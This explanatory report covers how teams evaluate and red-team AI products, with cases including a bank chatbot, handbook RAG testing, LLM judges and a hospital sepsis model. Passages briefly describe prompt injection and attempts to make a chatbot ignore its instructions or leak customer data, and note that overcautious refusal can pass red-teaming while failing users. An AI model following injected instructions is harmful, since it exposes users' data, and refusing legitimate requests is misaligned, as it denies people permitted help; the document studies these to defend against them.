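# Model evaluation and red-teaming as the work of data science and machine-learning teams

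## What model evaluation and red-teaming are, and who does them

Model evaluation means measuring how an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a product built on one, performs on chosen tasks, using a stated method, to inform a decision. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make such a product fail or cause harm, with people or programs acting as users or attackers. Organisations that build or buy AI leave much of this work to their own data scientists and machine-learning engineers, often alongside security specialists and experts in the relevant field, such as fraud investigators or doctors. The results help the organisation decide whether to launch a product, what to change before launch, and what to monitor afterwards.

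*Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (Iglesias, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the British bank NatWest tested a customer chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process and generate language. The chatbot questions customers about their cases and sorts each case into a category. The bank keeps the exact application confidential.

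### Model and system

The model is the trained component that takes in text and produces text. The system is the whole product around it, including data sources, filters, interface and users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot, a system that a developer builds by combining a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface.

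Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, shows how much can lie between the two. Its customers can make a payment by typing "Transfer RM10 to Mike". *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how one in-house language model, with a small add-on for each task, screens the message for abuse, works out what the customer wants, and extracts the recipient, bank, account number, amount and purpose. Further checks cover the account balance, transfer limits and money-laundering rules. The customer then sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit it, and larger transfers also need two-factor authentication.

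*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates model-level evaluation, which mostly measures general capabilities, from product-level evaluation, which includes the interface and the setting of use. A bank needs product-level evaluation regardless of what the model's maker has published about the model itself. A test of the model alone would count a misread amount as a failure, although the customer might still catch it on the summary screen. The same test could give the model a perfect score while an overcautious filter turned honest customers away.

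### Five activities, one chatbot

Evaluation and red-teaming are related to three other activities. Validation is a review of whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use, usually by people who did not build it. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with the relevant standards, policies or procedures. Monitoring is the continued measurement of a model in real use after its release. The five activities share many tools, and the same spreadsheet of results may be used for several of them, but each is done to answer a different question about the chatbot.

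| Activity | What it asks of the chatbot | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How often does it sort a case correctly, and how good are its replies? | Scores on a test set (a fixed collection of examples), with the method behind them |
| Red-teaming | Can someone talk it into ignoring its instructions or revealing another customer's data? | Findings: recorded failures, each with steps to reproduce it, a severity and an owner |
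| Validation | Is it sound, and does it suit this bank's customers and this use? | A reviewer's judgement, often with conditions |
| Audit | Did the bank follow its own rules and outside standards in building, testing and approving it? | A report on where practice departed from the rules |
| Monitoring | Does it still work for the customers who use it now? | A running record of performance, alerts and incidents |

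The NatWest team built simulated customers to test its chatbot. Each was a language model given a real customer's past conversation, case details and transactions, and sometimes instructed to act angry, anxious or confused. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, then rated the conversations on qualities such as factual accuracy and empathy, and human specialists held test conversations of their own. Performance stayed stable across most moods, but confused customers gave the chatbot too little information, and more of their cases ended without a clear category.

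The red-teamers at the same bank tried manipulation, inappropriate content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Iglesias and colleagues also used what they call green-teaming, which looks for legitimate questions that the filters wrongly block. Both tests matter because a chatbot can most easily pass red-teaming by refusing nearly everything, which would make it useless to customers.

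NatWest's researchers use "validation" for the whole programme, which is broader than the meaning given above. Such differences are common. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats evaluation as the umbrella term and testing as one method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. It also separates validation from verification, which checks only whether a product matches its specification. A chatbot can match its specification and still be wrong for the bank if whoever wrote the specification misjudged what customers need. NIST was still asking for comments on how to define these words when it published a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026.

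### Construct, metric and criterion

Suppose the bank wants its chatbot to be helpful. Helpfulness is a construct, the quality an evaluation is meant to measure. A metric is a rule that turns observed behaviour into a number. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that several metrics could stand in for helpfulness, including the share of tasks that users complete and their satisfaction scores. These two can give different results, since a customer who leaves happy with a wrong answer about a disputed payment still raises the satisfaction score. A criterion is the value that a metric must reach for the result to be acceptable, such as 95 cases in 100 sorted correctly. The data don't determine that value, so somebody at the bank has to decide how many wrongly sorted customers it can accept.

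Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that evaluators should write down what a construct means in observable terms before choosing a metric. Their example is text that demeans social groups. A team might define it through particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal, and then count how often those patterns occur. The bank would need to decide whether "helpful" means that the chatbot resolves the case itself or quickly hands a distressed customer to a person. Complaints staff and customers can debate a written definition without knowing any machine learning, but they can hardly do so if it is left implicit in a scoring program.

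The NatWest work shows how metrics can diverge. To check whether simulated customers were realistic, its researchers compared the simulated messages with real customers' messages from 600 past conversations. The best version scored 0.85 out of 1 for similarity in meaning but only 0.19 for shared words and phrases. Iglesias and colleagues interpret this as the same content in different words, which seems fair. A personality questionnaire revealed a difference that neither score captures. The simulated customers came across as less anxious and irritable than the real ones, since language models tend towards politeness. Good results with such customers are therefore weak evidence about furious ones, although instructing a simulated customer to be angry partly addresses this.

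### Where the two practices come from

Evaluation on held-out data developed alongside pattern recognition. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs scanned 1,800 letters and digits from 50 writers, as Hardt and Recht (2021) recount in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, adjusted a recognition method on the characters of 40 of the writers and tested it on those of the other 10, where it got about 60% wrong. This may have been the first split between training and test data. Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) treats designing a machine and testing it as distinct processes that use different samples. A machine tested on the samples used to design it could score well by memorising them. Testing on separate data spread in the late 1980s, after David Aha, a doctoral student, put online a collection of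 datasets that researchers could use to compare their results.

Red teams come from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) notes that the US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled Soviet behaviour. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems.

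The older purpose of red-teaming was to question a plan before anyone acted on it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have reduced this to looking for flaws in finished models, and they want red teams to start by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. Their reading of the history is sound, though a team with such a broad role would overlap with ordinary product planning. Practitioners have not settled on either meaning. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the term's meaning "fuzzy", and NIST observes that some uses of it within AI contradict one another.

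### What language models changed

Bledsoe's program had 36 possible answers for each character, one of them correct, whereas a chatbot can receive almost any sentence and return almost any other. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain how this complicates the classic method in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. Often there is no single correct answer to score against. Replies also depend on earlier replies, so an early misunderstanding can spoil the rest of the conversation. Scoring then needs judgement from people or an LLM, and either can be wrong.

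Teams also find that the same test gives different results on different runs, a problem that van der Maden and colleagues trace through earlier research on practitioners. This affects red-teaming too, since an attack that fails nine times may work on the tenth, and a fix may appear to work only by luck.

Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, notes that users can prompt a single language model to attempt nearly any task, so no one test set can represent all its uses. The bank therefore has to build tests for its own use of the model. Hardt also points out that nobody outside the developer knows what text the model has learned from, and that text may include the test questions. Sculley and colleagues consider this leakage the most serious problem, and would treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that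 rule, a bank's private transcripts can no longer serve as a clean test after one run on another company's servers. The rule is cautious, since a contract can forbid the company to train on them.

The many uses of these models widened the range of harms that red teams consider. Security specialists are more familiar with break-ins to computer systems than with chatbots that give biased or abusive replies. The chip maker NVIDIA staffs its AI red team with both security professionals and data scientists. It deliberately includes harm and abuse, which it describes as foreign to many security practitioners, in the same assessments as technical flaws.

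### One release, from building to checking

Suppose the bank is preparing its chatbot for launch. The team building it, made up of data scientists, engineers and a product manager, chooses a model, writes its instructions, connects it to the bank's records and tests the chatbot as it goes. Often another company made the model or the entire chatbot. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is one that uses the system in its own work. Each knows only part of what a tester needs. According to NIST, the developer of a model understands how it works but is unlikely to know how customers will use it, while those who use it know the setting but lack the technical insight.

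A system's builders, a separate team or hired specialists may run the evaluations and red-team exercises. Builders know the system best, but they are likely to test for the failures they have already thought of.

The results go to the person or committee that decides on release. Some tests are blocking evaluations, meaning a failure stops the release until the team fixes the fault or someone with authority accepts the risk. The risk that remains after testing and fixes is called residual risk, and launching means accepting it, whether or not anyone formally signs off. Under NVIDIA's published approach, management should ideally have approved an exception for anything that falls outside the company's security rules.

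Each finding needs someone responsible for fixing it. If the chatbot reveals account details, the fault may lie in its instructions, a filter or the model, which can belong to two different teams and an outside company. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to track findings, rank them by risk, fix them and then verify that the fixes haven't caused new faults. Without this process, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

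Once the chatbot is live, an operations or data team monitors it and might track how often the filters trigger, how long conversations last and how many cases end without a category. When a new version of the underlying model comes out, the sequence starts again. The NatWest framework allows for this by replaying old conversations through the new version before the bank switches to it.

Other people check that this work was done. In a bank, independent validators provide effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Internal auditors check whether the teams followed the process, and outside assessors may check this again.

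Job titles vary so much between a hospital, a bank and an AI company that their organisation charts are hard to compare. It is easier to compare who tests, what evidence they use, who can stop the release, who must fix the faults the tests find, and who checks the testers. In the NatWest paper, Iglesias and colleagues describe the first two at length, although they give no accuracy figure for the chatbot itself. On who checks the testers, they report that the LLM judge agreed strongly with the bank's specialists on objective measures, but this doesn't show how well it rates qualities such as empathy. They thank the specialists for feedback that helped to improve the model, but don't say who had to fix the faults or who could stop the launch.

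## How product teams test software built on language models

Unlike NatWest, many teams that put a language model into a product have no researchers to build simulated customers and no specialists to check the results. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on such products, at organisations from start-ups with fewer than five staff to Fortune 500 companies. Their products included a system that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, a legal research tool, voice assistants for cars and an assistant for creative writers. Most of them used models that another company had trained, so they could change the instructions, data and interface around the model but not the model itself.

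### What the teams do

The interviewers sorted what they heard into ten practices.

| Kind of work | Practice | Interviewees (of 19) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Informal "vibe checks" | 12 | Trying prompts by hand and judging whether the replies feel right |
| | User feedback | 17 | Thumbs up or down; watching users think aloud |
| | Expert review | 15 | Lawyers checking legal accuracy |
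| | Automated tests | 13 | Public benchmarks, word-overlap scores, LLM judges |
| Designing evaluations | Drawing out criteria | 14 | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" |
| | Choosing metrics | 14 | Picking one number that managers can follow |
| | Making methods reusable | 11 | Building an internal test platform |
| Organisational work | Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 | Workshops to settle what each group means by quality |
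| | Documenting methods | 6 | Cards that define each metric |
| | Arguing for evaluation | 10 | Making the case for money and early involvement |

Teams usually start with vibe checks, some of which are fairly orderly. The designer of the writing assistant ran the same prompt for several fictional characters and used a spreadsheet to score how much each reply sounded like the character, out of ten. User feedback is the most common practice, but a thumbs-down on a legal answer doesn't show which of many possible mistakes the user saw. Watching people use the product is more informative. An interviewee who works on car voice systems described engineers dismissing a response as a bug while the test user was delighted with it. Automated tests had the worst reputation, and only three of the 19 interviewees were actively using an LLM judge.

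Large companies have similar habits. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then emailed a survey to 12,878 more. They received 332 responses, of which 182 covered work on language models. In the survey, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 36.3% reported that teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently, and 46.5% reported that the choice of metrics tends to be ad hoc. Van der Maden and colleagues misquote the first figure as a share of teams' effort and the second as the share of teams that have proper mechanisms. The response rate was below 3%, so the survey may overrepresent people with strong feelings about testing.

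In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents at multiple companies. These agents are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Among 31 practitioners who described how they evaluate agents already in use or on trial, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used LLM judges. In 15 of 20 detailed case studies, the team had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers. All these interviews and surveys took place before 2026, so the shares may have changed.

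### Results without a next step

Van der Maden's 19 interviewees described four problems that earlier researchers had already documented. Ten struggled to get colleagues to agree on the purpose of an evaluation, 13 struggled to define what "good" meant, 13 had trouble choosing a method, and 10 faced technical limits or a shortage of people. Seventeen also described a fifth problem, which was new to the literature. Their teams had collected results but couldn't tell what to change, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

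Sometimes a test result is vague. One tester told a team that its training chatbot seemed patronising, and the cause could have been its tone, its assigned persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. A precise score can be just as hard to use when several components might have caused it. One data scientist described a problem caused by a combination of six things, which took a separate set of tests to untangle.

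Diagnosis matters less in other cases. A researcher asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how far an answer is supported by the documents the system retrieved. They said they would "monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. The team had no criterion for acting on the scores and nobody with the authority to apply one, and more precise measurement would not have solved either problem.

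### Building an evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company has a chatbot that answers employees' questions from the staff handbook. A search component retrieves passages from the handbook, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The team begins by collecting real cases. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in bug reports and support requests. That is enough early on, when each change to a product tends to have a large effect. To measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, the team also needs a random sample of employees' questions, say 200, including some that the handbook doesn't answer, where the chatbot should say so. Privacy rules can make real cases hard to collect. Microsoft's developers are often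 not allowed to read customers' conversations, and 42.1% of survey respondents said that their test cases depend heavily on synthetic data.

Next the team chooses what to measure. For the handbook chatbot, three things are enough to start with: whether the search found the right document, whether the answer is grounded in what the search found, and whether the answer is correct. The team then writes a scoring guide that defines a pass and a fail for each, with examples of borderline cases. The guide has to specify, for instance, whether an answer passes if it gives the right number of days of parental leave but omits that employees qualify only after a year. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

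A grading guide usually needs revision once grading begins. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading outputs changes their criteria. This effect, which the paper calls criteria drift, makes it hard to fix the standard in advance. Teams can grade a practice batch, revise the guide as often as necessary, and then freeze it before scoring a fresh batch.

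Two people who know the handbook now label the same sample without seeing each other's verdicts. Their raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each pass 80 of 100 answers, by chance they would both pass 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4 (0.2 × 0.2), agreeing on 68. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 12 disagreements are the most useful result, since each points to a sentence in the guide that needs rewriting.

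### Checking an LLM judge

Two people can't label every answer after every change, so the team may use an LLM judge for routine scoring. First, the team has to compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels. A judge that passed every answer would agree with either labeller on 80 answers out of 100, but its kappa would be zero and it would miss every wrong answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which raw agreement was also higher than kappa, at 0.80 compared with 0.59 on the same data.

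*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a test of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. People and an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, scored its answers from 0 to 2. On groundedness, their averages were close, at 1.632 and 1.667, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.400. On correctness, the judge gave higher scores than people did, averaging 1.442 against 1.240, and kappa was only 0.144. The researchers had given the judge the retrieved text, which is enough to check groundedness but may not be enough to tell whether the policy itself is right.

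Judges can do much better than this. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers to factual questions into three categories and matched human labels 90% to 93% of the time, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88. Broader qualities are harder to score. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning. The judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than the humans did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. That average was an unreliable standard because the humans barely agreed among themselves. A team with similar results should fix its scoring guide before concluding that the judge is at fault.

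A judge can score consistently and still be biased, so teams also need to compare its verdicts with people's. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that two of 21 judges gave nearly the same scores on repeated runs but strongly favoured answers based on the order in which they appeared. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each quality being assessed and letting it return "Unknown" when it lacks information. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send the judge's low-confidence verdicts to experts and spot-check a random sample of the confident ones.

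### Setting the criterion and rerunning the test

The team sets its criterion before it sees the results, because afterwards it could make almost any score look acceptable. The criterion's wording matters as much as its number. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a paper on machine-written reports about humanitarian emergencies, notes that the project's plan required agreement of at least 0.7 between judge and human but didn't name the statistic. All four judges reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa.

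For the handbook chatbot, the criterion might be 180 correct answers out of 200, and a named manager would decide what happens if the score falls short. The team should allow for sampling error and correct the score for the judge's known mistakes. It then reruns the test after every change to the instructions, the search, the documents or the model, and adds new questions from time to time so that it doesn't tune the chatbot only to the old ones.

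People also need to read the answers behind the scores, since the test may be faulty. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the company fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

### Forty wrong answers

On its first run, the handbook chatbot answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly, or 80%. This does not meet the criterion, but the team cannot tell from the score what to fix. They therefore check which document the search retrieved for each question, and find that it retrieved the wrong one in 28 of the 40 failures. For simplicity, suppose the search found the right document for all 160 correct answers.

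| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right document retrieved | 160 | 12 | 172 |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Retrieval succeeded on 172 of 200 questions, or 86%. When the model had the right document, it answered 160 of 172 questions correctly, or 93%. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall 80%.

With these two scores the team can estimate how much each repair would raise the overall score. Perfecting the answering step, by rewriting the instructions or paying for a stronger model, would add at most 12 correct answers, for a total of 172, still short of 180. If the team perfected retrieval and the model kept answering 93% of questions correctly, about 26 of the 28 failures would disappear and the score would rise to about 186. The team therefore has to improve retrieval to meet its criterion. A team that looked only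 at the overall score might well have used its month to rewrite the instructions.

The estimate assumes that the 28 questions are no harder to answer than the rest. The team can check this by rerunning each question after giving the model the right document.

"Retrieval" still covers several faults. The handbook page may be missing or out of date, or the system may have searched for the wrong thing. For systems that write their own search queries, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) attributes a failure to the search engine only if at least one query used the right names and asked for the missing information, and otherwise to the query. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) has a longer list of error types, with examples and advice on fixing each.

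A team can't assume that its errors divide between retrieval and the model in the same proportions as another system's. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% of one system's errors to retrieval and 31.0% to the model's handling of correct evidence. Most of the rest arose in steps that the handbook chatbot doesn't have. On one set of trivia questions, retrieval accounted for 47% of errors.

Separate scores also make groundedness easier to interpret. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated leave policy is fully grounded but wrong. High groundedness with low correctness suggests a problem with the search or the documents. The student policy chatbot's human scores show this pattern, although the averages alone can't establish the cause.

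A complaint such as "patronising" is harder to break into separate parts. For these cases, van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, recording the effect, and then keeping or reversing the change. This is slow, but the alternative one of their interviewees described was to throw everything out and start again.

### Is informal judgement only a stopgap?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should help teams do them well instead of trying to replace them. They point out that general benchmarks have limits, that outputs vary between runs, and that users can reasonably disagree about which output is better. Familiar metrics often give teams a number but no obvious next step, and new evaluation tools can seem not worth the time they take to learn. Informal checks can also catch faults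 that nobody thought to measure. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed such a fault in a GPT-4o update, which the company released in April 2025 despite their doubts.

Teams need formal measurement partly so that they can compare judgments. Without a shared definition of "helpful," a team can't compare two colleagues' impressions, or one person's impressions from March and June. Wallach and colleagues call for written definitions, which make these comparisons possible. According to Anthropic, manual testing and intuition take a team surprisingly far at first, but once a product is in wide use and people complain that it feels worse, a team without formal tests can't tell a real decline from noise.

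The practitioners interviewed valued vibe checks, but they were describing their own work, and nobody compared their products with ones tested in other ways. The interviews therefore don't show that vibe checks lead to better products. Many interviewees were also trying to make their testing more systematic, and some of the results they couldn't use came from vague impressions.

The two sides overlap. Measurement in the social sciences also begins with interpretation, and one Microsoft interviewee called the choice of metrics "really a social science problem". *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that people who vibe-test models write prompts suited to their own needs and judge the replies by personal criteria, and it built a trial evaluation method around both habits. Informal judgement seems indispensable for discovering what to measure, but it is a poor way to establish that one version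 is better than another. Someone has to read the handbook chatbot's answers to notice that they sound cold, but reading a dozen of them would be unlikely to reveal that 70% of its errors begin in the search.

### Who does the work

Van der Maden's 19 interviewees were six researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two people in marketing. When a team has no evaluation specialist, the people building the product test it, and two kinds of knowledge are often scarce.

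Experience with data helps product teams test software built on language models. Software engineers are used to tests that must all pass, and a Microsoft interviewee had to explain that 63 failures on a benchmark can be acceptable because they show the system's limits. About a third of survey respondents at Microsoft had involved data scientists in writing tests. An engineer on a team without data scientists said they didn't know what was going wrong or how to fix it.

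Testing also requires knowledge of the subject. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team of developers and teaching experts who wrote their criteria together and combined the experts' scores with developers' judgement and an LLM judge. The experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made criteria hard to write. Short labelling sessions would probably suit them better, with a developer turning their remarks into a scoring guide.

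For the handbook chatbot, the experts are the human resources staff who already answer these questions. They can label answers and correct outdated pages, while an engineer runs the tests and repairs the search. Anthropic tried several arrangements for its own evaluations before settling on a central team that maintains the testing tools, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run them. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks using Claude Code, which it sells.

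### When the vendor changes the model

A company that rents a model can't keep it indefinitely. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and Anthropic at least 60 days, while OpenAI and Google can shut down preview versions after two weeks. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, traced how open-source projects on GitHub responded. An estimated 82% of switches away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Human coders classed 40% of these late switches as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned. Some failures were invisible, as when a program that identified animal breeds began to return "Golden Retriever" every time.

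In the projects Kim studied, only 4.5% of developers' notes on model swaps mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. A larger share of the swaps, 11%, added at least one line of testing code. Most of these projects seem to have swapped models without measuring the effect, though companies with private code may do better.

Switching to a new model can be risky even when its average score is higher. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. If a new model gains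 ten correct answers about office parking but loses six about sick pay, its score rises, but it may be a worse product. The handbook team should therefore compare the old and new models question by question.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same test under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small formatting differences. An employee reading the answer might never notice these differences, but a payroll program that expects an exact format could fail.

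Xu and Wu could not have established any of the 457 reliable changes they found from a single answer per model. Asking each of 200 handbook questions 50 times would produce 10,000 answers from each model, so a small team might repeat only the questions where a mistake would be serious. The team can also expect fewer changes than Xu and Wu found, because they chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

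Vendors may also alter a model without renaming it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of a silent change. A single failure could equally be ordinary variation between runs. Scheduled tests would help to distinguish the two, and 29.6% of Nahar's respondents had tried them. If a vendor updates or retires the model used as the LLM judge, the team also has to check the new version or replacement against the human labels before comparing new scores with old ones.

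A Microsoft engineer told Nahar and colleagues that whenever the team changes models, it has to rerun its evaluations, repeat the red-teaming and get approval from an internal safety board. The team then runs an A/B test, in which some users get the old version and others get the new one. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept its old models running alongside the new ones because upgrades broke its product. A team can do this only until the vendor shuts the old models down.

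## A hospital tests a bought sepsis-prediction model on its own patients

A hospital that buys a prediction model also receives the vendor's test results, but these come from other hospitals' patients. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked such results for the Epic Sepsis Model on patients of the university's hospital system, Michigan Medicine. Their study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021, was an external validation, a test on patients from a place that had supplied no data for building the model.

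Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but doctors often can't detect sepsis until it is well under way.

### The model and the vendor's figures

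The sepsis model runs inside the patient-record software that Epic Systems sells to many American hospitals. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version. Every 20 minutes it turns the data in a patient's record, including any antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic recommended a threshold between five and eight, and Michigan Medicine's operations committee chose six.

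Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health systems and covered 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic's documentation and the results it had reported with other health systems put the model's area under the curve (AUC) at 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

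### What the Michigan researchers measured

HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers used their own rule to decide who had developed sepsis, one close to the definitions of the public insurer Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Medicare's rule requires two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By the combined rule, 2,552 stays involved sepsis.

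Most of the results below come from Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In the formulas, a hospital stay is a true positive (TP) if it had both an alert and sepsis, a false positive (FP) if it had only an alert, a false negative (FN) if it had only sepsis, and a true negative (TN) if it had neither.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
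|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUC) | How well the scores rank patients by risk | Chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half | 0.63 |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match what happens | Among patients with a predicted risk of p, the share who develop sepsis should be p | Poor |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases with an alert | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 33% |
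| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis who have no alert | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are right | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 12% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of patients without an alert who have no sepsis | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 95% |
| Alert burden | Share of all stays with an alert | (TP + FP) ÷ all stays | 18% |

A model can have good discrimination, meaning that it ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones, and still be poorly calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk will develop sepsis. Halving all of its predicted risks would not change the ranking or the AUC, but a doctor who read the new numbers as probabilities would badly underestimate the danger.

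### Twenty-two true alerts and 159 false ones

In the study, 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays (6.6%) involved sepsis. At that rate, about 66 of every 1,000 stays involve sepsis. The model flags 33% of those and, with a specificity of 83%, wrongly flags 17% of the other 934.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

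Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would still miss 44 of the 66 cases.

A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, but patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more alerts than all the real cases could. The general formula makes the dependence on prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) explicit:

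positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan's prevalence, even a much better model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, would produce 53 true alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 stays. The negative predictive value of 95% is less impressive than it looks, because 93% of patients had no sepsis. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. A model that never raised an alert would classify 934 of 1,000 stays correctly, while Epic's classified 797 correctly.

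False alarms take up staff time and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. They also cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to warnings that are usually wrong.

### Why the vendor's figures didn't carry over

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and departments, and that clinicians miss cases, but he said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition.

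Later work at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, shows how much the definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the second version of Epic's model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three definitions. A Medicare-based definition gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. The CDC's gave 3,881 cases and 0.85, and Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, gave 5,832 cases and 0.89. The spread of 0.09 is large, though smaller than the gap of at least 0.13 between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

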